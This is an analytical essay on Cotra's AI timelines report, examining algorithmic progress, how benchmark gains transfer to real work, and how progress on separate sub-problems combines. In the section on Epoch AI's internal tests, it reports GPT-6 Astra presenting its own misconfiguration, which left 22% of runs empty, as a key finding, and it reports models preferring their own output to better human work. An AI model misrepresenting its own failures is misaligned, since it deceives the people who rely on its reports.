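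If progress slowed gradually, with each year's gain in OOMs proportional to the OOMs left before the ceiling, the medium-horizon requirement would fall by 1.9 OOMs in the first 20 years instead of 3. The evolution requirement would still be about 3 × 10^36 FLOP in 2100, nearly three times Cotra's figure. Her medians for 2100 therefore fit better with progress that stays near full speed until close to the ceiling, although they are too rounded to rule out a gradual slowdown.

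### Breakthroughs

The halving times cover only what Cotra calls relatively incremental and steady progress, from repeated improvements to network designs and learning algorithms. She separately considers the chance of a breakthrough that makes it broadly feasible to train a transformative model when this was previously impossible or astronomically difficult. A halving time can't describe such a change, so a forecaster needs the probability that the breakthrough happens by a given year.

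Breakthroughs matter most for the 10% probability that Cotra assigns to outcomes beyond all six hypotheses. If, for illustration, a sufficient breakthrough had a 1% chance of arriving each year, it would have a 26% chance of arriving within 30 years. Applying that chance to the 10% would add less than three percentage points to the probability of transformative AI. Breakthroughs would add more if they could also make transformative AI achievable under the hypotheses that require the most compute, such as evolution at 10^41 FLOP.

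The two kinds of progress are hard to separate in the data. Hernandez and Brown recorded the Transformer as a 61-fold efficiency gain in translation, though many people would call it a breakthrough. A measured trend already includes the large advances of its period, so adding a separate allowance for advances of that size would count them twice. Cotra mostly avoids this by reserving the term "breakthrough" for changes that make an infeasible project feasible.

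A common criticism of her forecast is that AI needs fundamentally new ideas and will therefore arrive later than she expects. Karnofsky replies that this need would make the forecast too early only if the breakthroughs were beyond what researchers can achieve in several decades. He adds that even moderate progress during that time could attract more talent and money to the field.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected a paradigm change that no rate of algorithmic progress could represent, much as people could build an aeroplane in 1920 but not in 1900. He thought that if existing methods would succeed only in the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones sooner, so breakthroughs deserved much more weight than Cotra's incremental trend. According to Astral Codex Ten, no such change had occurred by 2026,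 and AI had come this far mainly through more compute.

### Nostalgebraist's objection

The blogger Nostalgebraist criticised the report mainly for depending on Moore's law, the trend towards cheaper computing, and raised algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Cotra's draft runs to more than 200 pages, yet it takes one of its four main inputs from a single paper about ImageNet classifiers. Nostalgebraist praised her for being open about this but complained that "she spent time on the wrong things", in a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten.

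Cotra's evidence came almost entirely from one paper. She also used the integer-programming trend, but it comes from the same paper, and she knew Grace's results through Christiano's summary. She then adjusted this thin evidence using her judgement, without any new measurements.

Astral Codex Ten says in Cotra's defence that she disclosed how uncertain she was about this adjustment and acknowledged that others might adjust the rate in the other direction. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the note posted with the report, Cotra explains that she had concentrated on the structure of the method and that many of the inputs were not well pinned down. She published a template spreadsheet for readers to fill in, along with her own best-guess, conservative and aggressive versions. The research organisation Ought helped her connect the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could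 see other people's estimates of the inputs.

This does not answer Nostalgebraist's complaint, which was about her priorities. It would be a good reply to an accusation that she hid the weakness, but Nostalgebraist did not make one. A reader can enter a better halving time in the spreadsheet but still has to find the evidence for it.

The report's text also discloses uncertainty that its final distribution of dates does not include. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra's inputs for algorithmic progress, hardware prices and spending are single values, so doubt about them does not widen the distribution. The distribution reflects wide uncertainty about the 2020 compute requirement, with medians from 10^28 to 10^41 FLOP across the six hypotheses, but none about the halving time or ceiling within each hypothesis.

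Astral Codex Ten suggests that if Cotra had used distributions, a formal sensitivity analysis, which measures how much each input affects the result, might have shown how much depended on algorithmic progress. The analysis would have had to vary the halving time and the ceiling together. In the medium-horizon example, shortening only the halving time, from two years to eight months, moves the date by one year, so an analyst might have concluded that the halving time hardly mattered.

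## When gains on a proxy carry over to another task

Cotra lengthened the measured halving times partly because researchers can reduce the compute needed for a transformative task only by working on proxies. Some methods help only with the proxy, so the compute needed for the transformative task should fall more slowly.

Cotra's conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a transformative model could benefit from progress on many proxies at once. In 2020, separate groups of researchers were improving image recognition, translation and game-playing. Suppose each has a 16-month halving time, 40% of the progress on each helps with the transformative task, and the useful methods do not overlap. The transformative task would then progress 1.2 times as fast as any single proxy, with a halving time of about 13 months. The conclusion is safer if the useful methods overlap heavily, for instance because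 every field adopts the same few good ideas.

### A transfer share

The following model is only an illustration, and Cotra did not use it:

rate on the target = transfer share × rate on the proxy + direct progress.

Rates are in halvings per year. The transfer share is the fraction of the proxy's halvings that also apply to the target. Direct progress is what researchers achieve by working on the target itself, and it is zero under Cotra's premise.

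Hernandez and Brown measured a halving time of 16 months, or 0.75 halvings a year. Cotra's halving time of 2 years is 0.5 halvings a year, which implies a transfer share of 0.67. Her halving times of 3 and 3.5 years imply shares of 0.44 and 0.38. The share multiplies the number of halvings rather than the total saving, so with a share of 0.44, the 44-fold saving on AlexNet's task over seven years becomes about a fivefold saving on the target.

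Cotra's halving times also reflect sub-problems and limited room to improve, so these shares are not her estimates of transfer. The implied share also depends heavily on which proxy a forecaster starts from.

| Halving time on the proxy | Share implied by 2 years | Share implied by 3 years | Share implied by 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 months (matching AlexNet) | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 8 months (statistical estimate from ImageNet) | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
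| 3.6 months (Epoch AI's best guess for current models) | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.09 |

If Epoch AI's figure is right, a two-year halving time requires that only 15% of current progress carries over. If the share stayed at 44%, the halving time would be about eight months.

### Poor transfer and inflated scores

A new method might greatly reduce the compute needed to train image-recognition networks without reducing the compute needed to train robots. Benchmark targeting is a separate problem because it can exaggerate the rate of progress even on the proxy. If developers fill the training data with questions like those in a benchmark, the score can rise by more than the ability it is meant to measure.

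Researchers can distinguish targeting from poor transfer by testing the same ability with new questions. A large drop in the score points to targeting. If the score holds up but performance on other tasks has not improved, the problem is transfer. Grace's comparison of SAT solvers on newly generated random problems checked for targeting.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a similar check on language models. Epoch AI had tested models on Slay the Spire, a nearly decade-old strategy video game about which the models already had a lot of information. Its researchers then tried the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest difficulty, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs in the original and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, since top human players win about 95% of runs there and 85% in the original. Even so, a model that relied entirely on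 memorised advice about the original should have done badly in the sequel. Some of that advice probably helps in the sequel too, so the check can't rule out a smaller effect from memorisation.

A forecaster who confuses poor transfer with inflated scores can easily count one problem twice. Suppose a benchmark suggests efficiency gains of one OOM a year, of which 0.3 OOMs come from targeting. True progress on the proxy is then 0.7 OOMs a year. If half of it carries over, the target gains 0.35 OOMs a year, which is a halving time of about 10 months. Another forecaster might compare the benchmark directly with real work and find a transfer share of 0.35. That share already accounts for the inflated scores, so discounting again for targeting would make the forecast of progress too slow.

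Nobody has a good estimate of how much targeting inflates the measured rates. The Epoch AI newsletter post that guesses 10x a year for software progress argues that targeting warrants only slightly more scepticism about fast rates, because models generalise to some extent, though its author wishes for a more precise answer.

### Algorithms, trained networks and data

How much of a gain carries over to another task depends on what improved. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, contrasts trained networks, which generalise badly, with learning algorithms, which generalise very well. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm can train a network to master either game. Researchers developed the Transformer for text, and it now also works for sound, images and the control of agents.

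Ideas have also moved from vision to language. ResNet made it practical to train very deep networks by adding shortcuts that carry a signal past some layers. The Transformer uses the same shortcuts throughout. Researchers train both vision and language models with Adam, a common rule for adjusting parameters.

The methods behind the AlexNet trend were less transferable. MobileNet, ShuffleNet and EfficientNet saved compute largely by using more efficient convolutions, which scan a picture with small filters. A standard Transformer language model has no convolutions. ResNet's shortcuts were adopted much more widely, but ResNet-50 never set an efficiency record at AlexNet's level of accuracy. The transfer share from the AlexNet trend to language models was probably low. This mattered little because language model developers were making direct progress of their own.

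An improved algorithm can help with any task that a developer trains a model to do, but a better set of worked examples in accounting may help only with accounting and related tasks. None of the 44-fold gain on AlexNet's task came from better data, because every network was trained on the same images. In recent language models, however, better data may account for most of the gain. According to the newsletter post from Epoch AI, much of this data is processed or synthetic and strongly targeted at tasks that developers want models to do well.

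Suppose that progress on the proxy is 10x a year, with one-third of it (in OOMs) coming from algorithms and two-thirds from data. If all of the algorithmic gains and a quarter of the data gains carry over, the transfer share is 0.5 and the target's halving time is about seven months. If none of the data gains carry over, the share falls to one-third and the halving time rises to nearly 11 months. Nobody has measured these fractions, but a forecaster who believes data drives most progress should probably assume a lower share than one who credits algorithms.

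The benefits of better data carry over to a new task only if the trained network generalises, and the evidence on this is mixed. Forethought judges that generalisation from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, still seems fairly limited. But Zvi's blog review, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, quotes Anthropic's account of Claude Fable 5.2 controlling physical robots on tasks for which it had never been explicitly trained. On RoboDojo, a benchmark in which a model controls a simulated two-armed robot from camera images, it beat most systems built specifically for robots. A network that knows only chess is therefore a poor guide to how a very broadly trained model behaves. However, even without explicit training on these robot tasks, Fable may have seen a great deal about robots, geometry and control software in its training data.

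### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with useful work by giving models tasks that its own staff do regularly. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) give three reasons to expect a gap between the two. Benchmark designers often aim to distinguish new models from older ones rather than from human workers, they tend to choose tasks that are easy to grade, and model developers sometimes train for the benchmark.

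The October 2026 round had 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. As Mantell and Stewart explain, each of the six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. Each model had one attempt at each task and no human help. Epoch AI marked the results against the standards it applies to its staff, so a score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

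Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with averages of 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that this does not put them 65% of the way to automation, because the items they missed may be the hard ones. Epoch AI would have rejected or sent back every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models under test. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch AI's style to copy, but it drew a chart too crowded to read easily. Models generally did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgement.

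Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. The average for the remaining tasks therefore understates the models' overall usefulness, and the same will happen whenever another task becomes easy enough to hand over.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for six models, including the two newest from Anthropic and OpenAI. These two shared the top position on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. None of the six met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the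 most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two models were roughly level on the index. In the October results, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 on the index by 169 to 166, but the two were about equal on Epoch AI's tasks. Among the highest-scoring models, small differences on the index were therefore a poor guide to which model would do this work better.

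The size of the November gap is uncertain. If the test still had about 11 tasks with one attempt at each, 17 points is less than two tasks, and a repeat could give a noticeably different result. The tasks also come from one employer with its own house style. We can't tell from the gap whether the cause is poor transfer or inflated benchmark scores, since either would let two models tie on benchmarks and differ at work. Some experience outside Epoch AI does fit the result, though. Zvi concludes in *AI #197* that GPT-6.2 Astra has the intelligence but took steps back on many forms of usefulness.

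### Tests built from paid work

The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from real freelance projects, including 3D models, floor plans, animations, audio and web applications. Human judges compare each model's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the model's work to be at least as good.

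According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best rate was 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. Part of the sixfold rise may have come from a better set-up around the models. Each project could run for up to 24 hours on a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Although a freelance client would care only about the final result, a forecaster of training compute should not credit all of the rise to training.

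The same study includes an unusually clear example of a proxy that became misleading as models improved. To save money, the researchers built an AI judge and adjusted it until it accepted projects from four older models at the same 3.3% rate as human judges. When applied to two newer models, it accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice the human rates. By human judgement, Opus 4.8 did about two and a half times as well as the older group, but the AI judge made the improvement look about sixfold.

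GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. Anyone who opened the 3D file would have noticed, but the judge could not reliably operate the software. This kind of error can occur without anyone training an AI model on the test. The judge exaggerated the rate of progress, but it still put the AI models in nearly the right order, so it might be useful for ranking them.

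Time horizons, a common summary of progress in coding, also failed to carry over to the Remote Labor Index. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can reliably complete, measured by how long they take a person. This method assumes that longer tasks are harder, but success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. Models finished some digital art and coding in minutes that would take people hours, but failed at jobs that take people less time, such as transcribing music.

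GPT-6.2 Astra did better on other tests of professional work. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a set of multi-step assignments, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026). The two scores cover slightly different tasks, because the leaderboard excluded nine of the 122 from Fable's score after a fallback model had done them. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) also ranked Astra first in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, which used 206 tasks from 14 specialised data suppliers, but they found it weak at software engineering.

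A test made of realistic work is still only a proxy for other work, so gains on it may not carry over. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam and 6.2 points higher on GDPval v2, OpenAI's internal test built from projects in consulting, finance and design. On Epoch AI's tasks, both models averaged 65%, GPT-6 Astra in October and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. If those two rounds are comparable, the gains OpenAI reported did not carry over at all to Epoch AI's set of office work.

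The choice of tasks matters for the same reason. Kan and colleagues criticise Agents' Last Exam and GDPval, the published forerunner of GDPval v2, for choosing fields by their share of GDP or from a standard list of occupations. GDPx leaves out fields such as government and real estate and concentrates on those where its makers expect the best models to matter most, including chip design, biology and AI research. A forecaster who defines transformative AI as AI that can do most paid work needs the broader sample of fields in the other two benchmarks, while one who defines it by its contribution to science would learn more from GDPx.

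### Training on the target itself

Since Cotra wrote, developers have begun to build training material from the work they want models to do. Much of it consists of reinforcement-learning environments, which are practice tasks that are marked automatically. A model might try to rebuild a piece of software. Tests then check whether the result works, and training strengthens the behaviour that led to success.

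Forethought gives several examples. A start-up called Mechanize turns complex real-world software into difficult environments. OpenAI reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations for Project Mercury. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, has moved from crowdsourced workers towards credentialed experts. In its newsletter post, Epoch AI puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending on data, including environments like Mechanize's, in the billions of dollars. IBTimes UK reports that OpenAI also trained GPT-6.2 Astra to follow the templates that professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents.

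Developers are also targeting AI research. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reports that Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was finally the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Developers have an advantage here over most other fields because the work happens in their own offices. If a model is bad at designing experiments, they can watch it fail, collect demonstrations from their own researchers and build a training environment for that skill.

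Cotra's premise therefore still holds for the whole transformative task but no longer for many of its parts. In the illustrative model, direct progress is now above zero, and it need not be very large to cancel her adjustment. With a 16-month proxy and a transfer share of 0.44, one extra halving every 2.4 years from direct work would bring the target back to a 16-month halving time. Any more would make the target progress faster than the proxy, and a forecaster should then assume a shorter halving time than the one measured on the proxy.

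How far direct training can go depends on generalisation. If a model that practises one research skill gets better at the others, a modest set of training environments might be enough. Otherwise, developers would have to train it on most of the work piece by piece. Forethought considers this piecemeal approach plausible for AI research, and suggests that developers might record researchers' screens or build environments for every part of the job. Covering the rest of the economy this way would be much slower, so Forethought expects developers to automate AI research first and then use it to find algorithms that learn from far fewer examples. Those algorithms would help with work across the economy, but only after AI had automated AI research, which could itself count as transformative.

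The other limit is that some parts of research are hard to mark automatically. A program can check whether code passes its tests, but it can't easily check whether an experiment was worth running or whether a report stressed the right finding. Models did worst on similar skills in Epoch AI's test. Developers who train mainly on what they can mark automatically may be improving the measurable parts of research and relying on transfer for the rest, so the proxy problem remains within the target task, though on a smaller scale.

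Forethought replies that AI could write good tests for skills beyond its own, because setting a difficult problem and verifying the answer is easier than solving it. This is convincing for mathematics and much of programming, but less so for the work in the Remote Labor Index, where the AI judge missed faults because checking a project required the same computer skills as producing one. Models in Epoch AI's test also tended to prefer their own output, which is another reason to doubt that they can mark open-ended work without help from people.

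### When the proxy and the target are the same model

The strongest reason to expect a high transfer share is that the same general model is now used for both benchmarks and real work. The networks in the AlexNet comparison could only label pictures, so cheaper training had no direct use elsewhere. By contrast, OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra fills in online forms, updates customer records, analyses scientific data, builds websites and tests whether they work. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, it scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. A new method that halves the cost of training such a model halves the training cost for all of these tasks.

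This is correct if the new model, which uses less compute, is as good as the old one at everything. But a halving time usually comes from matching a score. Suppose new methods and better data let a developer reach last year's mathematics score with a tenth of the compute. The new model may still be worse than last year's at planning research, and matching last year's planning ability might take a third of the old compute. Progress would then be one OOM on mathematics and about half an OOM on planning, so the transfer share would be roughly 0.5 even though a single model did both tasks.

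General models have very uneven abilities. Latent Space reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems. Yet the model could not complete one of Epoch AI's tasks to an employee's standard. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) finds Fable 5.2 almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. Mollick's standard leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and most complete jobs.

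Unevenness alone does not make the transfer share low, because the share compares rates of progress. If doing a job always took 100 times as much training compute as passing a related benchmark, both requirements would fall at the same rate and the share would be 1. The job would become feasible later than the benchmark, so the forecaster should add two OOMs to the requirement and leave the halving time unchanged. A longer halving time is justified only if the gap between the benchmark and the job widens.

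It is hard to tell whether the gap is widening. The rise on the Remote Labor Index from 2.5% to 15.8% and Epoch AI's partial automation of its charts show that AI is improving quickly at real work as well as on benchmarks. But the rise on the index can't be converted into halvings of compute, and some of it reflects larger training runs rather than more efficient ones. To estimate the transfer share, researchers would need to know how much training compute an older and a newer model each took to reach the same standard of real work, and developers often keep that figure secret.

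## When several sub-problems must each progress

Cotra's other reason for lengthening the measured halving times was that a transformative model might need progress on several partly independent sub-problems, such as vision, language and motor control. Her passage on algorithmic progress makes this argument in one sentence, without a calculation. Whether it justifies a longer halving time depends on how progress on the sub-problems combines. Three sub-problems with halving times of 8, 16 and 36 months could give a combined halving time of almost three years or of less than five months.

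### Costs that add up

Suppose a developer trains vision, language and motor control separately, and each takes a third of the total compute in the base year. The compute for one part halves every 8 months, for another every 16 months and for the last every 36 months. After t months, the fraction of the original compute still needed is

(2^(−t/8) + 2^(−t/16) + 2^(−t/36)) / 3.

After six years, the three parts need 0.2%, 4.4% and 25% of their original compute, so the total has fallen about tenfold, an average halving time of about 22 months. Progress then slows, because the part that improves most slowly accounts for nearly all the remaining compute.

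| Period | Fall in total compute | Average halving time | Slowest part's share of the cost at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years 0 to 6 | 10.1x | 22 months | 84% |
| Years 6 to 12 | 4.6x | 33 months | 97% |
| Years 12 to 18 | 4.1x | 35 months | 99% |

The slowdown comes from parts halving at different rates. If every part halved every 16 months, the total would too, however many parts there were. The total can never fall more slowly than its slowest part. A forecaster who uses this rule to lengthen a halving time from 16 months to three years must therefore believe that some part takes at least three years to halve and makes up much of the total.

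The average halving time depends heavily on the slow part's initial share of the cost. If that share is 1% and everything else halves every 16 months, the average over the first six years is still about 16 months, and the slow part does not reach half of the cost for almost 16 years. If it starts at a third, the average over 20 years is 29 months, which is within Cotra's range of 2 to 3.5 years. Her adjustment is reasonable under this rule if there is a slow part that starts with about that share.

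A part can also use most of the compute while making up very few of the training examples. In Cotra's formula, the compute for each training example is proportional to its horizon. If 99% of the examples have a horizon of one second and 1% have a horizon of a year, the average horizon is about 3.7 days, and the long examples take more than 99.999% of the compute. Reducing the compute needed for the short examples would therefore have almost no effect on the total.

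Cotra tried a simple model of how the number of examples might fall as horizons lengthen. A fixed fraction of the examples have a one-second horizon, the same fraction of the remainder have the next horizon up, and so on to a billion seconds, or about 32 years. The average horizon is 15 minutes if that fraction is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%. She began her research inclined to think the longest-horizon skills would dominate, above all the ability to learn complex new skills efficiently, but finished it very uncertain. If they do dominate, the halving times for vision and language matter little, and the forecaster needs a rate of progress in efficient learning, which none of her sources measured.

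On the other hand, a model may not have to be good at every part of a task. A game of Dota 2 lasts about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's system learned to play it well with a horizon of only about two minutes. Cotra attributes this largely to fast combat skills that made up for mediocre strategy.

### Parts that must all arrive

Some sceptics treat the sub-problems as a checklist. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive work, will take as long to achieve as it takes to solve all of these problems.

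When several sub-problems must each progress, the forecaster combines their probabilities. Suppose vision, language and motor control each have a 50% chance of being good enough by some date. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are good enough is 12.5%. If they are perfectly correlated, so that they all succeed or all fail, it is 50%. If there is an even chance that one common cause decides all three, and they are otherwise independent, the chance is about 31%.

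The assumption of independence affects the joint chance more as the number of sub-problems grows. Six independent problems at 50% each have a joint chance of 1.6%, and each would need a probability of 89% for the joint chance to reach 50%. If problems at 50% each are perfectly correlated, the joint chance is 50% for six problems, the same as for three.

This rule delays the arrival date without necessarily lengthening the halving time. Suppose language is 8 OOMs of effective compute away from the required standard and motor control is 10 OOMs away. If physical compute grows 3.6-fold a year and both requirements halve every 16 months, language reaches the standard after 10.2 years and motor control after 12.8. The 2.6-year gap comes entirely from motor control's higher requirement, so lengthening the halving time as well would count the same difficulty twice. If motor control's requirement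 also fell more slowly, halving every 36 months, motor control would reach the standard after 15.2 years.

### Gains that multiply

The combined rate is much faster when each improvement applies to the whole training run. Suppose that better network designs halve the compute for the run every 8 months, better data halves it every 16 months and better ways of adjusting the parameters halve it every 36 months. The number of halvings per month is then

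1/8 + 1/16 + 1/36 = 0.215,

which is a halving time of 4.6 months. In six years the total falls about 46,000-fold, compared with tenfold when the same three rates apply to separate costs. A fourth source of improvement would make progress faster still. This is the most favourable case, since it assumes that each saving is just as large when developers combine it with the others.

Part of Cotra's estimate works this way, because her formula for training compute multiplies its terms together. If one group of researchers halved the FLOP per second every three years and another halved the horizon at the same rate, the compute requirement would halve every 18 months.

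Her argument for a longer halving time therefore holds only if the sub-problems are abilities with their own costs, rather than different ways of making the same training run cheaper. Vision, language and motor control are abilities of this kind. The argument also requires that at least one expensive ability improves more slowly than the tasks in the measured trends, and that progress on the faster abilities does little to speed it up.

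Her sentence could also be about researchers' time rather than compute. If one group had to work on three problems in turn, and halving the cost of each took 16 months, halving the total would take 48 months. But separate groups were already working on vision, language and robotics in 2020, so the work did not have to happen in turn. Researchers' time would be the limit only if these fields competed for the same people.

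### Time horizons across domains

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published the widest comparison of rates of progress across abilities in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). It had already measured the 50% time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, on its own software and research tasks. It found that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024.

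For the later study, METR took nine existing benchmarks and estimated how long people needed for the tasks in them. Leaving aside lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions, its model amounts to

chance of success = σ(β × log2(h / t)),

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and σ is the same S-shaped function as in the ImageNet equation. The slope β measures how much harder long tasks are than short ones. It averages about 0.6 on METR's own tasks, so a model with a one-hour horizon should complete a two-hour task about 35% of the time. Many benchmarks publish only an overall score. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that score.

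| Domain | Time horizon in early 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics contests and programming | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Using a computer through its screen or a web browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

Video has no horizon because length barely affects difficulty. A question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments in it.

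Computer use seems to have started late rather than progressed slowly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or just under two years at one doubling every four months. METR also puts the lag at about two years. Part of it may come from one narrow weakness, inaccurate mouse clicks, to which the original OSWorld paper attributed 75% of the failures it examined. When Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI?* appeared, the best systems scored a little over 40% on OSWorld, while people scored about 73% and typically took under two minutes per task. GPT-6 Astra's 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0 is not directly comparable, but computer use has clearly improved since METR measured it.

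Self-driving is better evidence for the sub-problem argument, because the rate of progress itself differs. Over six years, a doubling time of four months gives 18 doublings, while one of 20 months gives fewer than four. Driving was also the only domain where METR used real-world results instead of a benchmark. With only one such case, we can't tell whether progress was slow because driving involves perception and control, because real roads are harder than tests, or because of something particular to Tesla.

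These doubling times aren't halving times for training compute, because horizons grow when developers train larger models as well as when they find better algorithms. A domain's horizon may also grow slowly because each doubling takes more effective compute, even if algorithmic efficiency is improving as fast as in other domains. The study shows that abilities improve at different rates, but not how much a forecaster should lengthen a halving time.

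METR's sample probably makes progress look too uniform. METR points out that people may choose benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon, and that the tasks are nearly always cheap to run and mark, which makes them easy to train for. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend on skills that these benchmarks mostly leave out. The human times are also rough. For one set of mathematics questions, a METR researcher timed their own attempts at a sample. Still, METR found exponential or faster growth in every domain where it could measure a horizon, so its data show no sign that progress has stopped on any ability.

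METR has not extended the comparison to the newest models. Its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, last updated in May 2026, still refers to the 2025 study for other domains. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also warns that its software tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so even the best-studied domain lacks a precise recent rate.

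### Differences within and between fields

Time horizons differ as much within software engineering as they do across METR's domains. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (Redwood Research, 2026) estimates that the 50% time horizon on a class of easy-to-check software tasks is around 20 times longer than on METR's tasks, and says a gap of well over 100 times is plausible. Its author had expected a gap of about four times. At one doubling every four months, a 20-fold difference is about 17 months of progress, not much less than the lag METR found for computer use.

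A forecaster who divides the transformative task into vision, language and motor control could therefore miss a more important division, between work that a program can grade and work that needs human judgement. The work that needs human judgement might be the slow part of every ability on Cotra's list.

Epoch AI's domain scores differ less. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on the mathematics version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and 164 on the software engineering version. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167 on software engineering. Overall, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, two or three points below the scores Epoch AI gave for October.

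The two models rank differently in mathematics and software engineering, so the two subjects are at least partly independent. They are far from fully independent, since the model that set the record in mathematics was also close to the best at software. These results are from a single date, so we can't tell from them whether one subject is improving faster than the other. Both subjects also consist of text and code on a computer, where we should expect the most overlap.

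History gives more reason to expect a gap for motor control. In *Moravec's paradox*, Erdil compares multiplying ten-digit numbers, which people find hard, with drawing a box around every cat in a photograph, which they find easy. Computers could multiply such numbers in the 1950s but did not match people at outlining objects until the 2010s. Moravec's paradox is the more specific observation that formal reasoning has been easier to build into machines than human-level perception and movement.

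A gap of 60 years is not a measured halving time either. Programmers wrote out the rules for multiplication, but nobody could write adequate rules for recognising a cat. Vision improved quickly once researchers trained large networks on examples, and the AlexNet trend measures part of that improvement. Robots could follow the same pattern. Cotra thought developers might use short-horizon training, some of it in simulation, to automate repetitive but dexterous factory work such as tying knots and folding. That would make it one of the items on her list that need less training compute. Fable 5.2's success on RoboDojo also suggests that progress on general models can help with movement. But RoboDojo is a simulation, and a robot in a real workplace has to cope with friction, worn parts and people who get in its way.

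The number of sub-problems that must progress can also depend on how AGI is defined. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) divides human cognition into ten abilities, including mathematics, visual processing and long-term memory, and weights each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. A model could reach 90% while still scoring zero on that ability. Because the definition requires AI to match a well-educated adult across the abilities, the date of AGI depends on the last one to reach that level, and the rate at which the total score rises can be a poor guide to that date. The definition excludes motor skills, so a forecaster who adopts it has no reason to lengthen a halving time because of robotics.

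### Davidson's share of tasks

In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson (2023) builds a version of Cotra's model in which AI gradually takes over more of the work. He replaces the short list of abilities with the share of cognitive tasks that AI can perform. His full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by the share of all 2020 earnings that people received for doing it. Cognitive tasks include the mental part of physical jobs, such as a plumber looking at the problem, choosing a plan and deciding what to do from second to second.

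AI counts as able to perform a task only if organisations could profitably use it for that task within a year of making this a priority, including any time needed to reorganise.

Every task in the model has a threshold, the effective compute at which a developer can train AI to do it. Davidson's median threshold for all cognitive tasks is 10^36 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. He places the threshold for 20% of tasks 4 OOMs lower, at 10^32 FLOP, and calls this difference the effective FLOP gap. The model fills in the thresholds between these points, and in its code the threshold for half of all tasks is about 5 × 10^33 FLOP. Going from 20% to 50% of tasks therefore takes about 50 times as much effective compute, and going from 50% to 100% takes another 190 times.

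In Davidson's model, better algorithms lower all of these thresholds at the same rate, so the hardest tasks come last only because they start with higher requirements. A harder sub-problem therefore widens the gap without changing the halving time. That is a sensible way to represent the two-year lag in computer use, but it could not represent self-driving if driving really does improve at a fifth of the speed of software engineering.

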